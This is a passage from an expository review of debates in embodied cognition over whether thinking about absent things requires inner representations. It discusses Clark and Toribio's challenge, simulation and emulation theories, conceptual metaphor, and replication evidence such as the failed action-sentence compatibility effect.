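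Wilson and Golonka regard this as a clear case of replacement, in which the dynamics of reaching take the place of the object concept. The results with no hidden object make this a persuasive explanation of the error itself. They do not show that infants lack the concept, because a baby may know where a toy is and still reach out of habit, as adults do when they look for the cutlery in the drawer where it used to be. The account also faces Bechtel's objection, because activation at B has to last after the toy is out of sight, and a trace at A can send the hand to the wrong place. Such states are not symbols, but they look much like inner states that stand in for something and can misrepresent it.

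### Does the body compute?

A defender of the computer model could also accept all these mechanisms and call them computers. The cricket's tube and eardrums turn a difference in the arrival of sound into a difference in response, and her nerve cells then in effect compare left with right. Roboticists use the term "morphological computation" for designs in which the body's shape, springiness or friction does part of the control or sensing.

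Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, goes further and regards the division between a brain that computes and a body that merely helps as a leftover from the dualism of mind and matter. The retina already processes images for particular tasks before they reach the brain, and a computer chip computes only because of how its circuits are laid out, which is a matter of shape. In his view, brains, bodies and chips differ in how they compute, and digital, analogue and mechanical computation suit different problems.

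If Brock is right, passive walkers and crickets are evidence only against the view that all computation happens in the head, or in symbols. But he deliberately adopts a very general notion of computation, and the more general the notion, the less it explains. If a swinging leg computes its next position, it is hard to say why a falling stone doesn't compute its landing time. Brock sees the need for a limit and holds that intelligence consists only of computations that follow certain special principles, but he says researchers have yet to determine what these are. Until they do, the claim that bodies compute is mainly a decision about how to use the word "compute". It is more useful to ask whether a mechanism contains states that stand in for things, and how it uses those states.

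### Why planning and proof are different

Wilson and Golonka conclude from cases like these that once the body and the environment count as resources for solving problems, replacing inner concepts and stored knowledge becomes inevitable. They add that anyone who accepts such explanations for crickets and wolves can hardly refuse them for people without denying that humans evolved from other animals. Their evolutionary argument is a good reason to look for these solutions in people, and the outfielder shows that the search can succeed. But people also evolved abilities that crickets lack, so the argument cannot settle how those abilities work.

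In the successful cases, the solution depends on the structure of the task. The ball, the flywheel or the singing male is present and gives off a signal that changes as the agent acts, showing which way to correct. Wilson and Golonka themselves stress that such solutions are specific to one task. Chapman's rule brings a fielder to the ball but doesn't help in deciding which base to throw to.

The example closest to planning is *Portia*, a jumping spider that takes long detours to creep up on its prey and loses sight of it on the way. Before setting out, the spider sits and sways from side to side, as if it were comparing routes. Wilson and Golonka argue that the swaying and the structure of the spider's eyes let it pick a successful path from what it can currently see, so it is "perceiving, not planning". That may explain how the detour begins, but it explains less about how the spider stays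 on course once the prey is out of view.

Mathematical proof is even less like catching a fly ball. Someone trying to prove that there is no largest prime number has nothing to track that changes as the answer gets nearer. Written working may provide some of the information that a fielder gets from the world, but the writer has to put it there. Planning is what Clark and Toribio called a representation-hungry problem, and baseball requires it too. With a runner on third base, a good outfielder decides before the pitch where to throw if the ball comes that way. The ball is not yet in the air, so there is no optical acceleration to cancel.

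## Does thinking about absent things need inner representations?

In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio used representation-hungry problems to challenge radical theories in general. Most later arguments about how much of human thinking those theories can cover start from their paper, *Doing without representing?*

### The challenge

Clark and Toribio accepted that robots like Brooks's and devices like Watt's governor work without representations, and questioned how much follows from this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

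1. Some robots and control devices behave sensibly without inner representations.
2. In each of these cases, something in the surroundings gives off a signal that can guide behaviour directly.
3. Much thinking has a target that gives off no such signal. Some targets are absent, such as a past event, a future meal or a situation that never arose. Others are present, but their signals are too unruly to rely on.
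4. People and some animals deal successfully with such targets anyway, so they must get the information from somewhere. The obvious source is an inner state that stands in for the target.
5. Nobody has yet explained this success without such inner states.
6. The robots and the governor therefore do not support the general claim that thinking does without representations.

The Pope's possessions are an example of an unruly target. His ring, robes, mitre and staff look nothing alike, and a good replica of the ring would look the same without being his. Clark and Toribio thought that a system able to respond to the whole group must bring these different sights under one inner representation and then use it. Confusingly, they called such targets "abstract", but classed numbers, which most people would call abstract, as absent because numbers give off no signals.

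Their example of an absent target comes from macaques. When macaques fight, support from a high-ranking female often decides the outcome, and she tends to support those who groom her. Macaques often avoid fighting an animal they have seen grooming such a female, even long after the grooming has stopped. The natural explanation is that they remember the grooming and have some inner record of each animal's rank.

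People can also think about something absent while dealing with things that are present. The philosopher Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, gives the example of walking round a supermarket to buy beans for tomorrow's coffee.

Clark and Toribio took their definition of representation from the philosopher John Haugeland. On his account, a system represents if it uses stand-ins to coordinate its behaviour with things that are not reliably present, and if those stand-ins belong to a general scheme.

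Many writers have treated the challenge as a proof that representations are necessary. Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, quote a 2011 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on embodied cognition, according to which a theory of intelligent behaviour without representations "faces insuperable difficulties". Clark and Toribio concluded only that the radical case against representations was unproven. They wrote that the radical theorist "vastly overstates her case", but that a representation-free explanation of thinking about absent things was not inconceivable. Radical theorists have since offered representation-free accounts of pretence, arithmetic and imagined action, but Facchin, who is on their side, admits that attempts to meet the challenge have not convinced their opponents.

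### Does absence make a difference?

Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin argue that a thing's absence does not by itself show that responding to it requires an inner representation. They imagine a woman who has had to walk round a sideboard in her hallway for years. Someone removes it, and one night she walks the same curve in the dark. If she did not represent the sideboard when she walked round it before, its removal cannot have made her start.

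Many researchers think that imagining a thing re-uses the processes of seeing it. The two share many brain areas, people who imagine an object make some of the eye movements they would make when looking at it, and random eye movements disrupt the image. Anyone who believes that seeing builds inner representations will conclude that imagining re-uses them. But someone who thinks that seeing is an active exploration of the scene, without inner representations, can regard imagining as a partial repetition of that exploration. Whether imagery needs representations then depends on whether perception does, which the two sides already disagreed about.

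Degenaar and Myin discuss unruly targets, such as the Pope's possessions, using the example of a small piece of iron. A hand, a puff of breath and a magnet can each move the iron, but its movement does not represent any of them. Likewise, an inner state does not represent the Pope's possessions merely because seeing any one of them produces that state.

This is correct, but the inner state has a further role. A person could use it to decide what to pack for the Pope's next journey, whereas nothing uses the iron's movement to deal with hands or magnets. Degenaar and Myin accept that someone might argue for representations from this wider role. They do not dispute that argument, but they point out that it no longer depends on the target being unruly.

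The sideboard is a less useful comparison because the woman's curve is an old habit that no longer fits her hallway, while the macaque's caution fits its situation well and may depend on something it saw only once or twice. The philosopher Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, also finds a gap in the treatment of imagery. If seeing is an interaction between a viewer and a scene, it is unclear how anyone could repeat it without the scene. Thinking about absent things also involves more than imagery, such as working out what would have happened if things had gone differently. Degenaar and Myin suggest that people learn such reasoning by using public symbols, such as speech and writing, and can later do it without any symbols, outer or inner. They do not develop the suggestion, though a radical theorist would need to explain how this is possible.

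Farid Zahnoun, another philosopher, thinks the challenge confuses what needs explaining with its explanation. When someone thinks of an absent friend, the fact to be explained is that the thought is about the friend. In his view, the challenge wrongly assumes that the explanation must involve inner items that are also about the friend. He thinks much of the argument's appeal comes from the unscientific principle that like causes like. That principle is unreliable, since a wave can travel round a stadium although no spectator travels with it. In *Explaining the reified notion of representation from a linguistic perspective*, Zahnoun (2018) suggests that language partly explains why people keep picturing representations as things inside the head that carry content.

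This is a good objection to anyone who argues only from what thoughts are about, but the macaque example does not need that step. Suppose two macaques meet the same rival today. One saw him groom the powerful female yesterday and the other did not, and only the first keeps out of his way. If the scene in front of them is the same, the difference must come from something that yesterday's event changed and that has lasted until now. This causal inference does not require the effect to resemble its cause. It does not show that the lasting change is inside the macaque, or that it is a representation, since a bruise is a lasting change too.

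### Stand-ins for sights and sounds

Sabrina Golonka and Andrew Wilson wrote in 2013 that replacing inner concepts was inevitable, but in *Ecological Representations* (2019) they accepted that thinking about absent things needs more than the perceptual signals that guide action. Other followers of Gibson, such as Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld, extend the idea of an affordance to cover social and linguistic possibilities. Golonka and Wilson object that nobody has shown how people could perceive such possibilities.

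Golonka and Wilson's own account starts from Gibson's claim that events produce lawful patterns in light and sound, such as the motion of a fly ball's image. They add that such a pattern stands in for the event, or "designates" it, in Newell's term. A fielder runs in response to the image's motion, and the running depends on where the ball is going, so for the fielder the image designates the ball's flight. The pattern in turn causes activity in the nervous system that preserves some of the pattern's structure and so stands in for the pattern. Golonka and Wilson cite van der Meer and colleagues, who found that the more closely infants' brain activity matched the pattern made by a looming object, the better the infants did the task.

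To explain how people think about absent things, Golonka and Wilson distinguish between using perceptual information to control an action and using it to select one. If a friend asks for the red cup, the words select which cup to pick up, while sight and the feel of your moving arm control the reach. Controlling an action requires constantly updated information. For example, experienced drivers who mimed steering without a car often made movements that would have been catastrophic on the road. Selecting an action may require only something short and familiar, such as a word. The brain activity that goes with a well-practised word can recur when nobody is speaking, and people experience this as inner speech.

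The main example is a door with the sign "Danger: Bear Inside". No light from the bear reaches the reader, but reading the sign sets off brain activity similar to what hearing the word "bear" would cause, and past learning connects this activity with keeping away. With training, a red circle on the door could have the same effect. The brain activity can lead the reader to run away, but the reader still has to see and feel the ground to control the running.

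Golonka and Wilson are willing to call this activity a representation, though they say their analysis doesn't depend on the word. The activity stands in for something, and they agree with the philosopher William Ramsey that standing in is the core of every theory of representation. They also hope that dropping the ban on the word will turn their colleagues' attention back to the nervous system and how it learns. They insist that these representations get their structure from patterns that events in the world produce, and so are not arbitrary symbols. This is meant to solve the grounding problem.

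Theorists who accept that an inner state stands in for a bear the person cannot see have conceded much of what Clark and Toribio wanted, whether or not they call that state a representation. Their theory has in effect moved towards the moderate side. The line between selecting an action and controlling it seems roughly right, although people who used a mouse to intercept fly balls could still manage for about a second after the balls vanished.

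The account is least complete for inventive thinking. Golonka and Wilson describe chains in which one piece of inner activity selects the next, depending on past learning and the present context, as "A" brings up "B" for someone who knows the alphabet song. Similarly, they treat the word "unicorn" as a tool for prompting actions, such as saying "a horse with a horn", so it doesn't need a real animal to refer to. This explains a stock answer, but not how someone who has never considered the matter works out whether a unicorn could wear an ordinary horse's bridle. Golonka and Wilson acknowledge that their analysis is very brief and that such problems need a lot of data.

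### The traveller in Milan

In a manuscript posted in March 2026, Facchin rejects the challenge of explaining thought about absent things without representations. He argues that it never properly arises, because it rests on the false assumption that when a target is absent or unruly, the surroundings generally do not supply the information the thinker needs. Only if that were true would there be a reason to look for the information inside the head.

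His counterexample is Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral. She cannot see or hear it from the airport, and she has no mental map of the city. But she gets there easily using railway signs, a metro map, her phone or directions from passers-by.

Facchin argues that people's surroundings usually hold information about absent things, because people put information there that would be inconvenient to carry in their heads. Sudoku solvers write the possible digits in each cell, and expert bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make. Several species of wasp also use a chemical to mark places they have searched, so they do not need to remember them. Robots with no memory store have learned to find their way through fairly complex mazes by using their position relative to the walls.

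Facchin's example of an unruly signal is sonar. Rocks and undersea mines return echoes with no obvious feature that tells them apart. Gorman and Sejnowski trained a connectionist network to sort them, and a version whose inputs connect straight to its outputs does so with high accuracy. Theorists usually look for representations in the layers between input and output, but this version has no such layers. Facchin argues that the connections themselves are not representations either, because they stay fixed while the network runs and no single connection corresponds to any one thing.

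Facchin offers a simpler explanation for the macaques. Macaques that are close to each other tend to spend time in the same places, and high-ranking animals often show their rank conspicuously. A macaque could therefore come to associate a rival with a powerful female by seeing them together, without consulting an inner chart of the hierarchy. He adds that researchers on animal behaviour normally accept an associative explanation where one is sufficient. But the association is still something inside the macaque that lasts when the female is out of sight. Facchin classes associations as non-representational, following common usage in that field. On Haugeland's definition, whether the association is a representation would depend on whether it belongs to a wider scheme, for instance one that let the macaque work out an animal's rank from its dealings with others.

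The obvious objection to the Milan story is that the presence of signs does not explain how people use them. Benedetta has to follow the sign for the metro and ignore the one for the toilets. She also has to understand the metro sign, since its shape does not show where the trains are. Choosing the right sign and understanding it both seem to require something in her head.

Facchin replies that these are questions about Benedetta's inner workings, on which he takes no position. He claims only that the surroundings make the information available, which is what signs are for. He points out that selection does not always require representations. The cricket selects the right song because her body barely responds to any other. He thinks representations would not solve the problem anyway, because something would then have to select the right representation, and so on without end.

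The last point is weaker than it looks. A calculator applies its rules without needing a further rule to choose among them, so the regress shows only that some selection must happen without representations, which defenders of representations can accept. The cricket is also a poor model for Benedetta, because its body picks out one kind of song, whereas she could use the same signs the next day to reach a football stadium. Which sign is right depends on where she wants to go, and that place is absent while she is at the airport.

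Facchin's reply also leaves much of the challenge unanswered. Clark and Toribio complained that nobody had explained such behaviour without representations, and an account that sets aside how Benedetta uses the signs does not explain it either. Their argument also does not require the surroundings to be uninformative in general. Facchin sets dreaming aside as exceptional, but the radical claim is that no thinking involves representations, so even a few exceptional cases in which the surroundings do not help would be enough to put it in doubt.

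He has a second, independent argument. Defenders of representations usually say that even ordinary seeing deals with unruly signals, since many different scenes can cast the same image on the retina. They also say that feedback from a moving limb arrives too late to guide it, so the moving body is in a sense absent. By their own standards, then, seeing and moving are representation-hungry. But Clark and Toribio concede that simple robots can sense and move without representations, so he concludes that radical theorists have already met the challenge.

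This is a problem for anyone who holds all of these views, but it is easy to give one up. Someone can agree that the image of a fly ball gives a fielder enough information to run to the catch, and still think that counting the windows of a former home requires an inner representation. Clark's own position leaves room for this because it includes a few inner models closely tied to action.

### Plans that outlast the moment

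Benedetta picks the right sign because of an intention she formed earlier. Schlosser argues that long-term intentions are representation-hungry in their own right, even if radical theorists can explain thinking about absent and unruly things. His example is a decision to go on holiday in April, somewhere with beautiful beaches. Weighing up such a holiday already involves thinking about something absent. Carrying out the plan also requires something that connects the decision with what the person does weeks later in different circumstances, and that guides the choices still open, such as the place, the dates and the flight.

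Schlosser argues that inner representations are the best explanation of how we think about absent things because they are the only plausible one. He supports this by going through the explanations that radical theorists offer, but he does not claim to prove that representations are necessary.

| What might explain the plan | How it would work | Schlosser's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Affordances | The person responds to opportunities as they come up. | A plan persists through changing circumstances, so present opportunities cannot explain it alone. |
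| Re-enactment | The person goes through the original deliberation again when the time comes. | People who get up early to catch a plane do not have to remind themselves why they are travelling. |
| Habits and dispositions | Deciding makes the person disposed to act in a certain way when the occasion arises. | This may work for inviting a friend to dinner on next seeing her. "Somewhere with beautiful beaches" does not specify an action, and the person may never have planned a holiday before. |
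| Skills learned from others | People learn to plan in company and later do it in their heads, as children move from counting on their fingers to mental arithmetic. | What they then have in their heads must be either dispositions, which do not explain planning, or representations. |
| Dynamical systems | The intention is an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to settle. | If the attractor belongs to the person and the surroundings together, it will not survive a change of surroundings. If it belongs to the person and has an abstract aim and sub-goals, it is a representation. |

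The most doubtful step is the assumption that a lasting inner state must be either a behavioural disposition or a representation. A radical theorist could propose a more elaborate state, such as a disposition to acquire further dispositions as April gets closer. But this state would have to steer the person towards beaches and away from ski resorts, whatever was on offer, and it is hard to see how it would differ from a representation of the aim.

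Schlosser says little about diaries and tickets, and Facchin could reply that people store their plans in these. That reply would only partly help him, because a diary entry is itself a representation, though a public one. Radical theorists have never denied that public representations exist. The entry also has no effect until its owner reads it and treats it as a plan to carry out.

Schlosser also uses his argument against the compromise view that planning needs representations but skills such as typing do not. Skills mostly serve plans, and he asks how a plan could start and constrain a skill unless both were representational. One answer, using Golonka and Wilson's distinction, is that a plan could select the action and leave perceptual signals to control it. An outfielder who has decided to throw to home plate can still reach the ball by running so that its image keeps climbing steadily,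 and following that rule does not require representing the plan.

### What could an experiment settle?

Some philosophers doubt that evidence can decide between these camps. They argue that researchers interpret results in light of what they already believe thinking is. Their doubt mainly concerns enactivism, a family of theories on which thinking consists in a living creature's active dealings with its surroundings.

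In the false-belief task, a child watches a doll put a toy away and leave. A second doll moves the toy, and the experimenter asks where the first doll will look for it. Children under four typically name the new place, and older children name the old one. Researchers who think people infer each other's hidden beliefs conclude that the younger children cannot yet do so. Enactivists such as Shaun Gallagher think people mostly perceive each other's intentions directly, in what they do. On their view, the older children have had more practice in giving reasons for what other people do, and the task does not test ordinary social understanding. Both sides can accept the result, and Gallagher does not expect any single experiment to decide the issue.

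Embodied cognition and the computer model are closer on absent things than their slogans suggest. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend a radical form of enactivism, accept that some human thinking has content, meaning that it can be true or false of something. They call the question of how such thinking arose the hard problem of content. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) presses them on this point. It argues that if reasoning about absent or hypothetical things involves stable operations that are sensitive to content, and these do not reduce to coupling with the present surroundings, then enactivists have to explain how creatures came to have them.

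Experiments can also settle narrower questions, such as where a system keeps a particular piece of information. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) describes a robot, studied by Beer and Williams, that had to remember a cue and compare a later object with it. When the robot could move, it kept the information in its relationship to its surroundings, so it could sense the difference directly. Its artificial neurons retained information about the cue only when the researchers kept it still while the cue was present.

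The same approach works with people. Researchers can take away the signs, the notes and the freedom to move, and see what people can still do. Someone who lies still with closed eyes and works out how many windows a former home had cannot get the answer from their surroundings. Although no result can force anyone to call the inner state behind the answer a representation, researchers can check whether that state can be wrong and whether the person can combine it with other knowledge to answer a new question. For example, a person who forgets the window on the stairs will give the wrong number, and may correct it after recalling that the stairs were never dark in the daytime.

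## Is offline thinking a re-run of perception and movement?

To count the windows of a former home, many people imagine walking from room to room and count as they go. Moderate embodied theorists take such experiences as a clue that offline thinking in general works by simulation, in which the brain partly re-uses the states it was in when the person saw, heard or handled the thing they are thinking about.

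### How a car becomes a concept

Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, worked out the most influential theory of this kind. One of his examples is a person getting to know a car:

1. The sight of the car activates many neurons at once. The person attends to one aspect of it, such as the shape of a wheel, and this singles out the neurons that respond to that aspect.
2. The brain stores a record of the activity of those neurons. As the person walks round the car, looks under the bonnet and climbs in, further records join the first, arranged by where each part is. Records of pressing the pedal, hearing the engine roar and feeling mildly excited join up in order of time.
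3. Later, with no car in sight, association areas, which link different parts of the brain, reactivate some of those neurons. The person can then anticipate how the car would look from behind, or what would happen if someone pressed the pedal.

Barsalou calls the stored records perceptual symbols. After a person has encountered many cars, the linked records form a simulator, which can produce any number of different simulations of cars. In his theory, the simulator is the person's concept of a car. The person recognises an unfamiliar vehicle as a car if the simulator can produce a simulation that fits it.

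People can also plan with simulations. Barsalou imagines a diner who wants to hide from someone entering the restaurant. By simulating the newspaper and the matchbook on the table, the diner can tell that only the newspaper would cover a face.

Critics of older theories of this kind pointed out that a picture contains more detail than a thought needs to. A photograph of a tiger shows a definite number of stripes, but people can think of a tiger without thinking of any number. Barsalou answers that perceptual symbols are records of neural activity and need not be conscious images. Some neurons respond to striped patterns regardless of how many stripes there are, and a record of their activity would represent a striped animal without specifying the number.

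He also argues that amodal symbols are redundant. They face the grounding problem, and nobody has explained how the brain translates what it perceives into them. A defender could give the amodal symbol for "dog" meaning by attaching perceptual memories of dogs to it, but those memories could then represent dogs without the symbol.

His last complaint is that amodal theories can explain any result after the fact. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of angular objects and asked whether the two objects had the same shape. Response times rose in a straight line with the angle between the objects, as if people were turning one of them in their minds at a steady speed. One would expect this if people re-use the processes of watching things turn. An amodal theorist can reproduce the result, for example with a rule that turns a description a few degrees at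 a time, but has no particular reason to choose that rule in advance.

The point about mental rotation is fair, but Barsalou's theory is loose in some of the same ways. His simulations can be unconscious, incomplete, distorted and different on each occasion, so an experiment that fails to detect one is only weak evidence against the theory. He acknowledges leaving many details open, including why people attend to some features and not others.

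### Moving a hand that stays still

Rick Grush conjectured that people mentally rehearse a movement with a circuit that predicts feedback, and he later developed this idea into a full theory. *The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) starts from ordinary movement. When the brain sends a command to the arm, it also sends a copy, called an efference copy, to the predictive circuit. Grush calls this circuit an emulator because it mimics the arm. Its prediction can be ready before the real feedback arrives.

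Predictions can be wrong and feedback is noisy, so the brain does best to combine them. Grush compares the problem with navigation at sea before satellites. A ship's crew calculate where the ship should be from its last position, engine speed and rudder angle, then take bearings on landmarks and adjust their estimate. They should rely more on the bearings where currents are strong and unpredictable, and more on the calculation when the bearings are poor.

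Engineers use a method called the Kalman filter to strike this balance. For a hand moving along a line, a simple version is:

prediction = last estimate + movement expected from the command

new estimate = prediction + K × (sensed position − prediction)

The gain, K, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the senses get. It equals the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the senses. Variance measures how widely errors scatter, so a source with a larger variance is less reliable.

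Suppose the brain's last estimate put the hand 10 centimetres from its starting point, and the new command should move it another 5. The prediction is 15. The muscles and joints report 18, a mismatch of 3. If the prediction has a variance of 1 and the senses have a variance of 2, K is 1/(1 + 2), or one-third. The brain corrects its prediction by a third of the mismatch, and the new estimate is 16. Other gains give other answers:

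| How far the brain trusts the senses | Gain | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores them | 0 | 15 cm |
| Their variance is 2 | 1/3 | 16 cm |
| Their variance is 0.5 | 2/3 | 17 cm |
| It trusts them completely | 1 | 18 cm |

The top row also describes imagination. In Grush's theory, a person who imagines a movement sets the gain to zero and blocks the command from reaching the muscles, while the copy still reaches the emulator. If the person repeats the same command, the estimate moves to 15, then 20, then 25, but the hand stays still.

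The best evidence that Grush cites for the filter concerns real movement. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan had people move a hand they could not see and then judge where it was. People overestimated how far the hand had gone. The error grew as the movements lengthened from half a second to one second, then shrank for longer movements. The researchers explained this by a slightly biased prediction whose error builds up until feedback corrects it. Neither prediction nor feedback alone could account for the pattern.

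For imagined movement, Grush cites evidence from brain scans and timing. Several areas that prepare movements are active when people imagine moving, although the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, usually shows little activity. Imagined actions take about as long as real ones. People tapping a finger back and forth between two targets cannot keep up beyond a certain speed, and the limit is the same when they only imagine tapping.

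These findings would also fit a simpler theory, on which imagining a movement is just activity in the motor centres that doesn't move the body. Grush objects that a command to the muscles is not the feeling of moving. A pilot who goes through the motions of flying in an empty room gets no instrument readings, whereas a pilot in a flight simulator does. Similarly, he argues, when the body isn't moving, a model of the body must turn the commands into feelings.

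Grush's theory is less of a challenge to the computer model than it first appears, because an emulator calculates a representation of the arm's likely state, and that representation can be wrong. Grush even allows for amodal spatial imagery. Someone could accept his whole account of imagined movement and still think the mind computes over amodal symbols when planning a holiday.

### Ideas nobody can touch

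Simulating a car or emulating an arm movement does not obviously help anyone think about justice or truth. Barsalou answers that people can also store and re-use inner experiences. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, illustrate this with someone who hears that there is a cup on the table. The hearer simulates the scene, looks at the table and notices that the simulation matches what they see. On this account, the concept of truth draws on the experience of a successful match.

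George Lakoff and Mark Johnson explain offline thinking through metaphor, which they trace to bodily concepts such as "up". They argue that people also reason with the structure a metaphor borrows, for example by thinking of time as space, with the future ahead and the past behind.

In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez extended the proposal to mathematics. In one of their metaphors, numbers are collections of objects, adding is putting two collections together, and subtracting is taking a smaller collection away from a larger one. Facts about collections then become facts about numbers. For example, 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3 because two collections can be combined in either order with the same result. Zero fits this metaphor poorly, because a collection with nothing in it is hardly a collection, and negative numbers don't fit at all, because a collection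 can't contain minus two objects. Another metaphor treats numbers as places along a path, with zero as the starting point and the negative numbers behind it.

Some proofs seem to work by re-running an experience. A monk climbs a mountain path from sunrise to sunset and walks down the same path the next day, again from sunrise to sunset. The task is to prove that he passes some spot at the same time on both days. The proof is easy for someone who imagines both walks taking place on one day, since a monk going up must meet a monk coming down.

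The proof that there is no largest prime number is hard to explain entirely as a re-run of perception and movement. Take any list of primes, multiply them together and add one. Anyone who tries to sort that many pebbles into equal groups, with a prime from the list as the group size, will have one pebble left over. None of the listed primes therefore divides the new number, so it must have a prime factor missing from the list. Experience with handling pebbles makes the left-over pebble easy to grasp. But with the first ten primes the heap would hold 6,469,693,231 pebbles, which nobody can simulate, and the proof has to hold for every possible list. Re-running an experience gives the thinker one step, but the rest of the proof requires something more general. Soylu (2016), in *An Embodied Approach to Understanding*, defends simulation theories but concedes that high-level mathematics is hard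 to explain by bodily activity alone.

The evidence for conceptual metaphor comes largely from language, and a word's history can mislead us about how people think when they use it. Fuchs (2026), in *The experiential basis of concepts*, notes that the German verb for reading, *lesen*, comes from a word for gathering, and he takes such origins as a sign that language keeps its roots in action. But a German speaker can read a newspaper without any thought of gathering. Fuchs also says that metaphor cannot fully explain abstract concepts, and that people learn them partly by working out meanings together.

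### Does the movement system do any of the understanding?

In 2008 Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza proposed another way to read the evidence for simulation. People may understand the word "kick" through an amodal concept that is connected to the brain areas that control kicking, so activity spreads to those areas once the person has understood the word. In the same way, Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but nobody concludes that they recognised the bell by salivating. Mahon and Caramazza accepted that sensory and motor information can enrich a concept on a particular occasion, but denied that the concept consists of it.

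Six years later, Caramazza et al. (2014) wrote that researchers still did not agree whether the findings supported embodied theories or fitted the older ones just as well. Much of the disagreement arises because both kinds of theory predict the same basic result.

| Possible result | If people understand by re-using motor states | If activity spreads from a concept already understood |
|---|---|---|
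| Foot areas become active when people read "kick" | Expected | Expected |
| The activity begins only after people have understood the word | Not expected | Expected |
| Disrupting the foot area makes "kick" harder to understand, but not "pick" | Expected | Not expected |
| People understand "kick" normally while the foot area is out of action | Not expected | Expected |

The bottom two rows matter most because they involve changing the motor system and observing the effect on understanding. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes simulation that understanding requires from simulation that contributes to understanding but isn't indispensable. On the second view, which is a middle position, disruption would cause a small, specific loss, and the person would compensate in some other way.

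### Art handed you the pen

For years the best-known behavioural evidence was the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. People judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from their body. Some sentences described a movement towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others described a movement away. People answered faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds on responses that averaged about 1,766 milliseconds. Glenberg and Kaschak proposed that people simulated the transfer, and that this prepared the hand to move the same way.

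Other laboratories reported similar effects, but Papesh later described nine attempts to produce the effect, eight of which failed. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) tested the effect in several laboratories in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. Kaschak and Glenberg both took part. The team published its methods and analysis plan in advance, and stated that any effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter for the theory.

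Eighteen laboratories recruited 1,492 people and kept the data of 1,278. Each person listened to 80 sentences, half of them nonsense, and held down a key while each one played. If the sentence made sense, they let go and pressed a button nearer to or farther from their body, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The average times native English speakers took to let go, in milliseconds, were as follows.

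| | Button towards the body | Button away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about movement towards the listener | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence about movement away | 1,941 | 1,942 |

Responses using the far button were one millisecond slower after both types of sentence. If the directions had interacted, they would have been slower after the first type and faster after the second. The data were consistent with an effect of at most about half a per cent in either direction, compared with nearly 9 per cent in the original experiment. The six laboratories that tested non-native speakers got much the same result, and none of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

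Morey and colleagues tested one version of the task, with spoken sentences, and measured responses to whole sentences. Motor activity might last only a word or two, and other experimenters have reported effects at particular words. Those reports now need the same kind of test, and the original effect no longer counts as evidence.

The failure does not favor Mahon and Caramazza's account either. If activity spreads from the concept of handing something over to the areas that control the hand, it might also have given the hand a head start. Both readings could therefore explain the effect, so its disappearance does not decide between them.

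### Lick, pick and kick

Brain imaging provides firmer evidence that the motor system responds to language. Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller found in 2004 that reading verbs for actions of the face, arm or leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick", activated different places along the motor strip, close to those active when people moved the tongue, fingers or feet. Fuchs reports that verbs for hand actions activate the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, on the left side in right-handed people and on the right side in left-handed people. This fits the fact that each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand.

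Fuchs takes the difference between left- and right-handers as a strong sign that people learned these verbs through their own actions. They may well have, but Mahon and Caramazza can explain the pattern too. On their account, a left-hander's concept of giving would be connected to the movements left-handers make.

Results for figurative language are mixed. Fuchs cites a study in which phrases such as "grasp a notion" activated the motor system as much as literal uses did. In 2009 Raposo and colleagues found that action verbs on their own activated motor areas but that idioms such as "kick the bucket" did not. This suggests that people can understand at least some idioms without motor activity. A defender of the re-run view can answer that "kick the bucket" means dying and has nothing to do with kicking.

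To find out whether motor activity contributes anything, researchers have to interfere with it. They can do this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends brief magnetic pulses through the skull. In 2005 Pulvermüller and colleagues stimulated the arm or leg area of the left hemisphere 150 milliseconds after a word appeared. People signalled with a lip movement whether they had seen a real word. Stimulating the arm area led them to respond faster to arm words than to leg words, and stimulating the leg area had the opposite effect. Willems and colleagues later stimulated the hand area of the left premotor cortex and found that people responded faster to verbs for hand actions, such as "throw", than to other verbs.

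These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that motor activity has no effect on how people process words. But people can decide whether a string of letters is a word with little grasp of its meaning. The stimulation also changed how quickly people answered, and it did not stop them from understanding "throw" in either study. The findings therefore fit the middle position better than the claim that simulation is necessary.

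Other evidence about timing suggests that motor activity follows understanding. Papeo and colleagues (2009) used magnetic pulses to stimulate the hand area of the primary motor cortex at different moments after a verb appeared, and measured the twitch in the hand muscles, which shows how ready the area is to act. Verbs for hand actions changed the twitch at 500 milliseconds, but not at 170 or 350, and only when people were thinking about what the verbs meant. Readers usually begin to understand a word in less than half a second, so activity this late looks more like a consequence of understanding than a part of it. Pulvermüller's study found an early effect, but the two studies used different measures and tasks, and the conflict between them remains unresolved. Studying people who have lost the use of a limb, or who never had one of the senses, is a stricter test of whether understanding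 requires movement and perception than magnetic stimulation is.

### Smiles and postures

Other experiments have tested whether the body's current position changes what people feel. In 1988 Fritz Strack and colleagues had people hold a pen in the mouth while they rated cartoons. Those who gripped it with their teeth, which pushes the face into something like a smile, reported more amusement. Azaad (2026), in *Studies reporting bodily feedback effects on motivation have poor evidentiary value*, describes what happened when others repeated the experiment.

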